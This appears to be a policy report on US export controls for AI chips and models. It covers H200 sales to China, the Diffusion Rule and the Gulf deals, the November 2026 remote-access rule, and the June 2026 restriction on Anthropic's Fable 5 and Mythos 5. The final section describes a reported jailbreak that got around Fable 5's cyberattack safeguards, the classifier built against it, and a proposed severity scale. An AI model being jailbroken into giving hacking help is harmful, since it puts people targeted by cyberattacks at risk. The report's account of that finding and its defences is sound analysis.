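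By then the main obstacle was the Chinese government, which wanted its companies to rely less on American technology. In August it let ByteDance and Tencent import their first H200s, case by case. According to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, the United States was thought to allow each company up to 100,000 chips, but most of them had to stay outside the mainland. By November some 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong without permission to enter the mainland, while several large internet companies had each received about 10,000, according to Reuters reporting in Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*.

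Ten thousand chips are few compared with 600,000, but they are not trivial by BIS's own standards. At about 15,800 TPP each, they total roughly 158 million TPP, about 13 times the licence threshold in BIS's November 2026 rule on data centres.

Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) points out that this figure covers the whole Hopper family, to which the H200 belongs. On 17 November Nvidia announced, without giving a reason, that it had stopped shipping such chips to China and planned no more shipments.

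Two press investigations raise doubts about how carefully officials reviewed the buyers. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three unnamed sources who said Kessler pressed his staff to speed up H200 approvals. The New York Times found that the listed address of one approved buyer, New Matrix, was empty. The company's owners had ties to a private equity firm already under American restrictions, as Cybernews' *Nvidia H200 chips approved for Chinese firms linked to sanctioned entities* recounts. An empty office doesn't prove that the chips went to the wrong people, but BIS asks exporters to describe the buyer's physical security, which seems hard to do for an empty office.

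Outsiders cannot check the reasoning behind the approvals, because BIS does not publish individual licences. But ECRA entitles the senior members of the relevant congressional committees to see the applications and supporting evidence. Two of them, Representative Gregory Meeks and Senator Elizabeth Warren, demanded the H200 records on that basis, according to Meeks's office.

### Dependence or military power?

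The government feared that a ban would send Chinese customers to Huawei, whose chips would improve as its sales grew. It argued that if Chinese companies could buy from Nvidia, they would keep writing software for American chips, and Nvidia would have more money for research into the next generation. Huang made much the same argument in months of lobbying. The government considered the H200 safe to sell because American customers already had better chips. By late 2026 the H200 was two generations behind Nvidia's best, and the government never granted Nvidia's request to sell the newer Blackwell chips to China, as The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* reports.

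Critics reply that China lacks computing power now and that armed forces can make good use of older chips. At a House hearing in January 2026, members and expert witnesses doubted that China was about to overtake the United States in AI. But they all warned that more American chips could greatly strengthen its AI industry and military, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026). If China is well behind, the sales may do more to narrow America's lead than to preserve it. Representative Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, called Alibaba and Tencent "Chinese military companies", according to W.Media's *The House Foreign Affairs Committee advances the AI Overwatch Act*.

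The two sides disagree mainly about whether access to American chips slows China's own chip industry. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* records the claim that controls encourage China to develop its own chips, but notes that Chinese policy already aims at self-reliance. The events of 2026 support that second point. When Washington offered the H200, Beijing turned most of the chips away, which suggests that it wanted independence whether or not it could buy. A government determined to avoid dependence will not become dependent because its rival relaxes a licence policy. (Its companies might have, had Beijing let them.)

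The same events also weaken the critics' predictions, since China's own restrictions kept out most of the chips whose sale they feared. Licensed sales were also not China's only source of chips. The Indian Express describes research that found numerical patterns in leading Chinese open-weight models. The patterns suggest that developers trained the models on Blackwell chips, which Nvidia could not legally sell to China. If so, Chinese developers already had some access to better chips than the H200, though smugglers are unlikely to match the quantities that Nvidia could have shipped openly.

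### Can the government charge for a licence?

Many people who had no settled view on the H200 objected to the payments. Paying 25 per cent of the price does not change what a chip can do in a Chinese military laboratory, so it does not remove any danger to national security. If the sale poses no such danger, national security gives no reason to charge. The Progressive Policy Institute, a Washington think tank that took no position on the technical questions, argued that officials should decide such cases by impartial analysis and "objective national security criteria".

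The defense that public revenue can outweigh a small risk is a national-interest argument, and BIS did not mention the payment in the January rule.

The payments also face three legal objections. The first is based on ECRA, which says that "no fee may be charged in connection with" the submission, processing or consideration of a licence application. Dong (2026) argues in *Trump's Illegal AI Chip Export Controls, and Who Can Challenge Them* that a share of the sales is plainly such a fee. Members of the House made the same complaint in a letter published by the Office of Rep. Linda Sánchez (2025). The government could defend the 15 per cent share as a separate bargain between the companies and the President, but Kendler, a former official quoted by Export Compliance Daily (2025), thought the legal authority "murky" even on that view.

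The government has a better answer for the 25 per cent because it collects the money as an import tariff under a different statute, Section 232, which the Supreme Court confirmed in February 2026 authorises tariffs. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026), the government's supporters might argue that the tariff could in theory fall on some chips that stay in the United States, and that a company could avoid it by making its China-bound chips in America. No court has interpreted ECRA's ban on fees, so it is unclear how broadly the phrase "in connection with" applies.

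Trump justified the tariff by America's dependence on foreign chips, but he exempted almost every domestic use, including data centres, research, start-ups and consumer products. The chips still subject to the tariff enter the country mainly because BIS requires them to be tested there before they go to China, so taxing them does little to reduce that dependence.

The second objection is that the Constitution's Export Clause forbids any "Tax or Duty" on goods exported from a state. The Supreme Court has allowed general taxes that also fall on exporters, but it has struck down taxes on documents and insurance that were part of the export process. It also permits user fees, which roughly match the cost of a government service. A percentage of the price is hard to defend as a user fee because it rises with the value of the order, even if the government's work barely increases. If a chip costs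 $30,000, a 25% charge collects $750,000 on an order of 100 chips and $75 million on an order of 10,000, though the larger order may take little more work.

Nvidia could ship H20s from Taiwan straight to China, so the government can argue that they were never exported from a state and that the Export Clause doesn't apply. The H200s do leave from American soil, because BIS sends them to the United States for testing. Collecting the money as a tariff gave the administration a statute to rely on, but it also strengthened the constitutional objection.

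The third objection is that only Congress may raise taxes. Dong argues that a charge meant to bring in revenue is a tax whatever the government calls it, and she cites Trump's remark about payment. That remark is stronger evidence against the 15 per cent, for which the White House had identified no tax law, than against a tariff imposed under a statute.

The companies that would pay have little reason to test any of these arguments in court. If Nvidia won, the government could refuse its licences. Two Nvidia shareholders sued in Delaware in January 2026, but asked only for access to company records.

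### Congress and the position in December 2026

Congress first tried to limit the sales through the GAIN AI Act of 2025, which would have given American buyers priority over Chinese buyers for AI chips. Nvidia, with support from the White House, persuaded lawmakers to drop it from the annual defence bill. In December 2025, after the H200 announcement, Mast introduced the AI Overwatch Act. According to Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump's H200 Approval* (2025), the bill would require the government to notify Congress of planned sales to adversaries, as it already does for large arms sales, and would cover every chip at least as capable as the H20. Roll Call (2026) reported that Mast's committee approved the bill by 42 votes to 2 in January. The committee's version would also ban sales of Blackwell chips to China for at least two years.

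Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* that by July lawmakers had moved to add it and two other bills to the defence bill. The Chip Security Act would require exported AI chips to carry a location tracker or some other safeguard against diversion. The Match Act would restrict sales of chip-making equipment. On 3 December Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval the three bills needed to enter the final text. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, attributes part of the momentum to a scandal in November.

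Both houses still had to pass the defence bill, which they have done every year for half a century. A veto would hurt Trump because he wants the military spending in the bill, as Darrell West of the Brookings Institution noted in Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026).

In early December 2026, BIS could therefore still license H20s and H200s for vetted Chinese buyers, but Nvidia was not shipping them and Beijing was letting few in. Blackwell and the newer Rubin chips remained barred. The latest version of the AI Overwatch Act would write the ban on Blackwell-class chips into law for at least 18 months, and officials could not lift it during that time even if they changed their view of what national security requires.

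## How were chips and computing power for other countries decided?

A Chinese company that cannot buy an American AI chip at home can try to get one through a middleman in another country, or rent computing power from a data centre there. By October 2023 BIS had seen Chinese companies doing this, so it extended its licence requirement for AI chips to the United Arab Emirates (UAE), Saudi Arabia, Vietnam and others, as Mondaq's *US Government Revises Comprehensive Export Controls On Semiconductors And Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023) explains. Since then the US government has tried a worldwide system of numerical limits, dropped it in favour of deals with individual governments, and in November 2026 made a rule that mixes numbers with official discretion.

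### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, days before it left office. The rule required a licence to send the most advanced chips to any country, but set out in advance how most buyers could get them. BIS wanted large clusters of chips to go only to places with a fairly low risk of diversion or misuse, according to Arnold & Porter's *Commerce Department Imposes Sweeping Global Restrictions On AI Technologies* (2025).

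Mondaq's *US Department Of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025) describes how BIS divided countries into three groups. Buyers in 18 allied countries and territories, including Germany, Japan and Taiwan, faced no limit on the number of chips they could have. Buyers in China and other places under American arms embargoes faced a presumption of denial. Every other country got a default allowance of 790 million TPP, which it could raise to as much as double by giving the US government satisfactory security commitments.

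Nvidia's H100 can perform about 989 trillion multiply-and-add operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2 × 989 × 8, or about 15,800. A country's 790 million TPP was therefore equivalent to about 50,000 H100s, or 100,000 with the full increase. A single customer could receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s, without a licence.

Large cloud companies could apply for one authorisation to build data centres in most of the world. In return, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025), they had to keep at least 75 per cent of their advanced chips in the United States and allied countries, and no more than 7 per cent in any one other country. A company with a million chips could have put up to 70,000 in Brazil, for example.

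A foreign buyer could have answered most questions about this system with simple arithmetic, but BIS had used a great deal of judgement in deciding which countries belonged in each group. Poland and Portugal belong to NATO but were not among the 18, so they got the same default allowance as countries with no American alliance. A national cap also does not reflect differences between buyers. If a few big data centres used up a country's allowance, even a trustworthy university there could lose its chance of a large order.

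On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying with most of the rule, BIS announced that it would not enforce it and promised a replacement. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) recounts that industry and allied governments had protested about the rule's effects. BIS argued that the rule would stifle American innovation, burden companies with paperwork and damage relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-class status.

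The replacement took 18 months. Meanwhile, the rule stayed in the regulations, and companies were unsure which parts still applied because some provisions only codified BIS's earlier guidance. BIS went back to requiring licences for about 40 countries. The rescission in November 2026 removed the country groups, the caps and the rule's control on model weights.

### Agreements with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia

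Without published caps, the number of chips a country could import depended on what its government could negotiate. In May 2025 the United States and the UAE signed an AI cooperation framework. BIS approved the UAE government and certain companies to receive AI chips, and the UAE promised matching investments in American AI infrastructure, according to Mondaq's *BIS Eases Export Controls On The UAE* (2026).

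Saudi Arabia reached its own AI partnership with Washington in November 2025, during a visit by the crown prince, who raised his country's promised investment in the United States from $600 billion to almost $1 trillion. The Commerce Department then authorised Humain in Saudi Arabia and G42 in the UAE to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. Both companies had to meet security and reporting requirements.

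A GB300 has a TPP of at least 36,000, so each company's share came to at least 1.26 billion TPP. The Diffusion Rule's default limit for a whole country would have been 790 million TPP. The chips are from the Blackwell generation, which BIS has never let Nvidia sell to China.

In July 2026 BIS raised the UAE's general standing under the export regulations and moved it into a group that it normally keeps for close allies. BIS cited the two countries' military partnership and the UAE's commitment to prevent diversion. Chips for the UAE still need a licence in principle, but BIS exempted a list of approved buyers, which Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A* (2026) gives in full. It consists of:

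- UAE government agencies, including the armed forces;
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and X.AI, with their subsidiaries;
- G42 and a related company, Core42, for 270 days.

The two Emirati companies' approval expires on 6 April 2027, according to Mondaq's *Moving Up The Country Ladder* (2026). To stay on the list after that, they must become "U.S. companies" or ask BIS for an advisory opinion. Other Emirati companies can also ask for one, and BIS will weigh national security, foreign policy and the applicant's compliance record. National Law Review's *BIS Eases US Export Controls for UAE* (2026) calls this process undefined and expects the benefits for some private companies to be limited in the near term. A company not on the list needs a licence, but its application carries a presumption of approval.

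A list of names gives those on it, such as Microsoft, a clear rule, but leaves the test as open-ended as before for everyone else. The bargain behind the list also mixed different kinds of reasons. A promise to guard chips bears directly on whether they will reach the Chinese military, whereas a promise to invest in American data centres does not, although it may well serve the national interest. Because neither government had to meet a published test, outsiders can't tell how many chips the UAE received for its security measures and how many for its investment.

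### The American AI Exports Program

American companies can also propose sales themselves. Executive Order 14320, which Trump signed on 23 July 2025, told the Commerce Department to create the American AI Exports Program and to invite groups of companies to offer "full-stack" packages. Each package has to combine:

- chips, servers and data-centre or cloud services;
- systems for preparing data;
- AI models;
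- measures to keep the models secure;
- applications for a particular use, such as health care or farming.

The companies must also name the countries they want to sell to, explain who will build, own and run the data centres, and list the federal help they want. The Commerce Secretary chooses "priority" packages after consulting the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy and the White House science office. The chosen packages get priority access to government loans, guarantees and diplomatic support. As a first step, the department asked the public in October 2025 how the programme should work.

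Most of these criteria concern what a proposal must contain, and a company can check them itself. But to choose between two complete proposals, officials have to decide which one better serves the national interest. Trump's stated policy was to extend American leadership in AI and make other countries less dependent on technology from America's adversaries. A commercially weaker offer to a country that might otherwise buy from Huawei could therefore beat a stronger offer to a country that would never buy from it.

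A selected package must still obtain any export licence it requires, because the order requires every package to comply with export controls. Commerce could therefore promote a package for Indonesia and later refuse a licence for the chips in it.

### The November 2026 rule on remote access

The promised replacement for the Diffusion Rule took effect on 19 November 2026. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that BIS used its powers under ECRA to issue the rule without advance notice or prior public comment. The public can comment until 19 January 2027, but companies must already comply.

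The rule's main innovation is section 744.24 of the export regulations, which requires a licence for chips going to data centres that give companies from China and certain other places access to more than 12,000,000 TPP (total processing performance). It applies worldwide and covers companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. An H100 has a TPP of 15,800, so the threshold equals just under 760 H100s. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports about 750. A data centre using GB300s would reach the threshold with about 330 chips or fewer.

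WilmerHale notes that the threshold is less than half of what the Diffusion Rule let a small buyer import each year without a licence. But BIS counts only the computing power that the restricted companies can use, not the data centre's total. Suppose an operator in Malaysia has 20,000 H100s. If it rents 500 to a Chinese company, it provides 7.9 million TPP and stays under the threshold. If it rents out 800, it provides 12.6 million and its supplier needs a licence to send more chips. Renting out 400 at each of two sites doesn't avoid the licence requirement if the sites share their workloads, because BIS adds linked data centres together.

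The rules also cover indirect access. If a Singaporean customer rents the chips to train a model for a Chinese company, the exporter must treat that computing power as going to the Chinese company, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Exporters therefore have to find out how a data centre checks its customers and who owns or controls those customers. If the data centre cannot or will not answer, BIS presumes that the exporter knew of a restricted use. Licence requirements also continue after delivery. If an operator starts serving Chinese customers above the threshold a year later, it needs its own licence, even if it is an American company.

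BIS excluded computing power used only for "commercial recommender systems", which rank, filter or suggest products or content, if the exporter files a report. A Chinese video app could use the exclusion to rent chips for choosing which clip a viewer sees next, but not for training a chatbot, because the definition leaves out any system that generates new content.

### Licences for five more countries

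The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever the buyer plans to do with them. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if their suppliers report the shipments every month, but section 744.24 still applies to them.

BIS will review applications for the five countries case by case. According to National Law Review (2026), it will consider the effect on US national security and foreign policy, how well the country's own export controls work, and how far the country cooperates with BIS on enforcement. BIS will also review data-centre licences under section 744.24 case by case, but it has not said which factors it will consider. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) lists this as one of the rule's main open questions.

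| Part of the rule | What a company can work out in advance | What officials still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres with Chinese or similar customers | Whether access exceeds 12,000,000 TPP | Whether to grant a licence; whether other shipments pose an "unacceptable risk" |
| Data centres that already had such customers | The deadline of 17 February 2027 | What "significant" computing power means; what penalty follows |
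| Chips for the five countries | Whether the destination is listed; whether the buyer has an American parent | Whether to grant a licence; which countries to add |

The deadline in the middle row is 90 days after the rule took effect. By then, any data centre that already provided "significant" computing power to the restricted companies must have a licence or face "future export restrictions". BIS didn't define "significant", though lawyers expect it to mean more than 12,000,000 TPP. It also didn't explain what happens to an operator that applies in time but gets no answer by the deadline. This could easily happen, because decisions took an average of 62 days in 2025, so an operator that spent a month preparing its application would hear back two days late.

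BIS also reinterpreted an older rule, which requires a licence for advanced chips exported "for" a Chinese company. It now maintains that the rule always covered chips in a foreign data centre if a Chinese company bought them or used more than half of the data centre's computing power. It advises companies that broke the requirement to report themselves. Even a clear 50 per cent threshold gives a company little help if BIS announces it after the data centre has opened. Morrison Foerster considers BIS's claims about past deployments contestable. BIS's earlier advice on computing services, which Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) dates to 2009 and 2014, gave companies some reason to read the old rule more narrowly.

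The uncertainty harms even companies that eventually get their chips. In CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia’s AI ambitions*, Matthias Hendrichs, an adviser to AI companies in Singapore, says he expects new projects with Chinese links to face months of delay, and that lenders will wait if nobody can tell them when the chips will arrive.

### Why these five countries?

BIS said it chose the five countries because of a "higher-than-normal risk" that chips sent there would end up elsewhere. The test is open-ended, and no exporter could have predicted that Brazil would meet it and India would not. The Commerce Secretary can add countries after consulting either the Secretary of State or the President's national security adviser, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026).

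Some evidence supports the choice of countries, though it doesn't explain why Brazil is on the list. Hendrichs observed that most reported cases of chips or computing power reaching Chinese companies in the previous two years had passed through Southeast Asia. Authorities in Singapore and the United States are investigating Megaspeed, a large Nvidia customer based in Singapore, on suspicion of diverting chips to China. Megaspeed maintains that its business is lawful.

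Singapore objected most. In a statement quoted in Ang (2026), *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*, its government defended the country as a "trusted international business hub" with a strong rule of law. Nvidia recorded 22 per cent of its global chip revenue in Singapore, but only 1 per cent of the chips are in use there, according to 2025 figures in HeadTopics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia*. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said this gap, which can look like smuggling, arises because most of the chips never enter Singapore and go straight from the factory to their final destination. He added that the government tracks the chips that do arrive and can help American officials check them. American officials had made such a check at Megaspeed in June 2025.

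If Wong is right, the sales figures are poor evidence of diversion, although traders who buy chips in Singapore and ship them on may still be diverting them. According to HeadTopics' *Singapore Assesses Impact of New US AI Chip Export Rules*, his government also complained that the US Justice Department and the FBI had done little to help Singapore's investigation.

Another criticism is that the exemption for American companies puts local cloud providers at a disadvantage. A Singaporean operator needs a licence for new chips, while Amazon and Microsoft can install the same chips nearby and only have to report them. BIS could answer that it can investigate and punish an American company more easily. But the exemption depends on where a company has its headquarters, not on how well it guards its chips, so a careful Singaporean operator gets no credit for its security until an official reads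 its application.

The timing also made the decision look political. The rule came out days after Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive amid a scandal over his ties to a former Megaspeed executive, and just as Trump set off to meet President Xi. Josh Gilbert, an analyst at the trading firm eToro, told CNA that the new controls could give the United States a "fresh bargaining chip". They may also give it leverage with the five countries. On 17 November Singapore's digital minister met Kessler, the head of BIS, and they agreed to work on arrangements to keep American chips available to trusted users in Singapore. The UAE's exemptions began with similar talks.

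### Who decided?

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published the rule in Kessler's name, but its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes the text as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. According to UA.News' *US restricts Chinese firms' remote access to AI chips*, Christopher Padilla, a former senior Commerce official, called it unprecedented for BIS to distance itself from its own rule this way. He thought it might be a sign that coordination between the departments on export controls had broken down.

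The departments had been arguing in public for some time. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent accused Commerce Secretary Lutnick of resisting tougher restrictions, and claimed that the Treasury, the Pentagon, the State Department and the US Trade Representative had wanted Megaspeed on the Entity List for months. Anews' *US tightens AI chip export rules to curb Chinas access* (2026) reports that Trump defended Lutnick, saying he had been trying not to damage relations with China. That is a foreign-policy reason for holding back a national-security measure, and ECRA does not rank either kind of reason above the other.

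The dispute matters to companies because the rule leaves so much to case-by-case review. The Treasury has no vote in those reviews, even though it helped write the rule and pressed for stricter controls.

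## What happened when the government restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5?

In June 2026, Lutnick restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5 worldwide with an "is informed" letter. BIS had used the same kind of letter to restrict Nvidia's H20 chip in 2025. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the 2026 restriction as the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model. The restriction lasted 18 days, and much of the reasoning behind it is still secret.

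### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released both models on Tuesday 9 June. They are the same model with different safeguards. Fable 5 went to the general public with heavy safeguards against misuse for hacking, while Mythos 5 went with fewer safeguards to a small number of Project Glasswing partners for defensive work (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026).

Anthropic had tested the safeguards beforehand with the US government and Britain's AI Security Institute, among others. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had approved Fable 5's release. A source in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) said only that officials knew about the launch and did not object. The second account fits better with the executive order of 2 June, under which review was voluntary.

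On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about research that Amazon's staff had done on Fable 5. The reported concern was that users could jailbreak the model, getting around some of the safeguards meant to stop it from helping with cyberattacks. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) cites sources who said that Jassy first mentioned the problem on a White House call about something else, and that he also worried about the hacking capabilities of other companies' models. Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, has refused to discuss the conversation, but Anthropic has confirmed that the government issued the order after learning of Amazon's research.

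On Friday morning Bessent met Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, and other senior officials. They spoke to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that afternoon. Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, and by about 10 p.m. Anthropic had switched off both models for all customers worldwide.

Anthropic said the shutdown was complete because the order took effect at once and it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. This is easy to believe of Fable 5, a mass-market product. Mythos 5 was used by only a short list of organisations, which Anthropic could presumably have checked one by one, though most of them would have had foreign employees too. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) suggests that the complete shutdown may also have served a political purpose. Anthropic's other models stayed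 available.

### What the letter contained

A US official confirmed that Commerce had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. Lutnick required Anthropic to obtain an individual licence before exporting or transferring either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that the requirement was to last until further notice.

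Green-card holders in the United States could probably still have used the models, because ECRA's definition of "foreign person" excludes permanent residents, though some press reports described the restriction as a ban on everyone except US citizens. The restriction did bar Anthropic engineers on work visas, even those whose job was to repair the safeguards.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the two provisions that Lutnick cited:

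- **Section 4817(b)(1) of ECRA**, which allows interim controls on emerging and foundational technologies that are essential to national security.
- **Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations**, which lets BIS require a licence if there is an "unacceptable risk" that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

Commerce had never used the first of these powers before, according to an export control expert quoted by Reuters. Four House members later asked whether Commerce had followed ECRA's process for identifying emerging technologies.

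Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give the military-intelligence concern some factual basis. But it knows of no precedent for using that concern to require a licence for every foreigner in every country. The government could reply that a Chinese intelligence officer can open an account from Canada or Germany, so a ban limited to China would be easy to evade. That argument works fairly well for a product anyone can sign up for. It is weaker for Anthropic's own employees, whose identities the company already knew. (Lawyers also dispute whether letting someone use a model online is an export at all.)

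Gizmodo's *Feds' Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic's Most Powerful Models* points out that Lutnick did not mention cybersecurity or Amazon's research. He explained how to apply for a licence and threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for disobedience, but did not tell Anthropic what it would have to change to get its models back. An ordinary licence application can take 90 days or more, so Anthropic, with its best products offline, had good reason to negotiate instead. Neither side appears to have disclosed whether Anthropic applied.

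### Two accounts of 12 June

The government's version comes mostly from unnamed officials quoted in a Politico report, *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026). They said they urged Amodei to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily, and one called export controls "a last resort after begging them for hours". They had consulted the National Security Agency (NSA) about Amazon's findings and believed they had proof. Amodei asked for more time and information but would not commit to withdrawing the model. This baffled officials who had heard him compare the dangers of Anthropic's technology to those of a nuclear bomb. David Sacks, a Trump adviser and former White House AI czar, gave a similar account under his own name and accused Amodei of refusing to fix the problem.

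A person close to Anthropic told Politico that the government gave the company 90 minutes to take the models down, without details of the threat, and that there had been no begging. Another source denied in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) that the company had refused to resolve the issue.

Both versions may be partly true. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the 90-minute deadline was given in a call at 1 p.m., so it would have expired at 2:30 p.m., nearly three hours before the letter. Officials therefore seem to have kept talking after the deadline passed. Some later accounts, including Gizmodo's, describe the 90 minutes as the time allowed for obeying the letter, which is hard to reconcile with a shutdown that took until 10 p.m. Even if the officials' version is entirely right, Anthropic lost two products less than a day after learning of the government's concern.

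That night, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the problem narrow and said the flaws the model had found were minor and already known. The company warned that applying the same standard to everyone would stop all new frontier models. It did not deny that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but it wanted a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

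More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts supported Anthropic in an open letter on 14 June. Katie Moussouris, the head of the security firm Luta, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's invitation and told Axios that the government's response was "way out of line" with it. Others thought Anthropic had brought this on itself. Peter Girnus, a security researcher quoted by Kahn (2026) in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, argued that a company that keeps describing its product as a weapon should expect a government to believe it. Girnus has a point, because Anthropic had been telling the public since April that the abilities that Fable 5's safeguards were meant to block were too dangerous for general release. Officials could reasonably treat a flaw in those safeguards as urgent, but that didn't mean they needed to cut off all foreigners before agreeing with the company on how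 serious the flaw was.

### Which reason was the real one?

Officials and people close to them gave at least four reasons for the restriction, and each would have called for a different remedy.

| Reason | Who gave it | What would have dealt with it |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign military intelligence might use the models | Lutnick, in the letter | Keeping such users out |
| Users could get around Fable 5's safeguards | Sacks, publicly, and several unnamed officials | Better safeguards |
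| A China-linked group may already have had access to Mythos | One unnamed person | Stricter vetting of partners |
| The government's own systems were not yet secure enough | One unnamed official | Time |

The last reason, which an official gave to Axios (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, 2026), would have meant that Anthropic could only wait. The official thought the work might take a few weeks.

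The suspected Chinese access fits the letter's legal basis better than the jailbreak does. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) attributes the claim of access to a single source, and Anthropic says the White House never raised it in their talks about the jailbreak and the export controls. But officials had an earlier grievance. Several weeks before the launch, they had approved 111 organisations to receive Mythos, and Anthropic then added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of links to China. *Lawmakers demand answers on the administration's Anthropic restrictions* (Duncan, 2026) reports that officials considered export controls at that point but held off when Anthropic cut the company's access.

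Herrera and Nolan cite a *Washington Post* report that the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. If so, Amazon's research may have given officials a chance to take a step some of them already wanted. Critics also suspected that the administration was punishing Anthropic for its earlier dispute with the Pentagon, but Sacks denied that it was.

### What changed between 12 and 30 June

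Talks began on 13 June, when Lutnick and Cairncross held calls for the government with Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder, and Sarah Heck, its head of public policy, according to Quartz (2026). Anthropic's senior technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department on 15 June, but Herrera and Nolan report that the talks had reached an impasse by the next day. Trump meanwhile turned down British prime minister Keir Starmer's request for an exemption.

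On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick 12 questions, which Rep. Liccardo's office published. They requested the technical evaluations behind his decision and asked whether officials had first given Anthropic the facts and a chance to fix the problem. They also asked who could restore access and by what criteria. They wanted a reply by 26 June.

On 26 June Lutnick wrote to Anthropic again, exempting a list of "trusted partners" from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's own. The letter set out no public criteria. The list covered more than 100 American institutions, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Lutnick cited "significant progress" and "appropriate safeguards" without describing either, and reserved the right to change the list at any time,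 as Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports. Fable 5 stayed under the full restriction.

Mythos 5, the model with fewer safeguards, therefore came back first. A weakness in Fable 5's safeguards could explain why Fable 5 stayed offline, but not why Lutnick had blocked Mythos 5, which relied much more on careful selection of its users. The exemption makes more sense if officials were worried about who those users were, because they could now approve each organisation by name.

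On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the whole restriction. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes him citing BIS's evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models. Fable 5 became available worldwide again on 1 July.

The main technical change was a new classifier, a small AI system that monitors conversations and blocks dangerous requests. Anthropic trained it to detect the technique in Amazon's report and says it stops the technique more than 99 per cent of the time. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming, and Fable 5 passes blocked requests to the less capable Opus 4.8.

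The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the Commerce Department that evaluates AI models, tested both the old safeguards and the new ones. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". This is favourable evidence from a government body, but the public learned of it from Anthropic, which benefits from it. If the old safeguards were already that strong, it is hard to see why their weakness justified an emergency order.

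Anthropic also made promises that went well beyond the jailbreak. It would give the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, report serious jailbreaks quickly, and set aside staff and computing power for joint research. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it began to draft a common scale for judging how serious a jailbreak is. In Anthropic's proposal, a jailbreak scores higher if:

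- it gives an attacker abilities that existing tools do not;
- it works for many kinds of attack;
- an attacker needs little skill or effort to use it;
- other people can easily find it.

Based on Anthropic's account, the June jailbreak would score low on the first point. With the scale, both sides would have had something specific to argue about on 12 June, though officials might still have scored the jailbreak differently.

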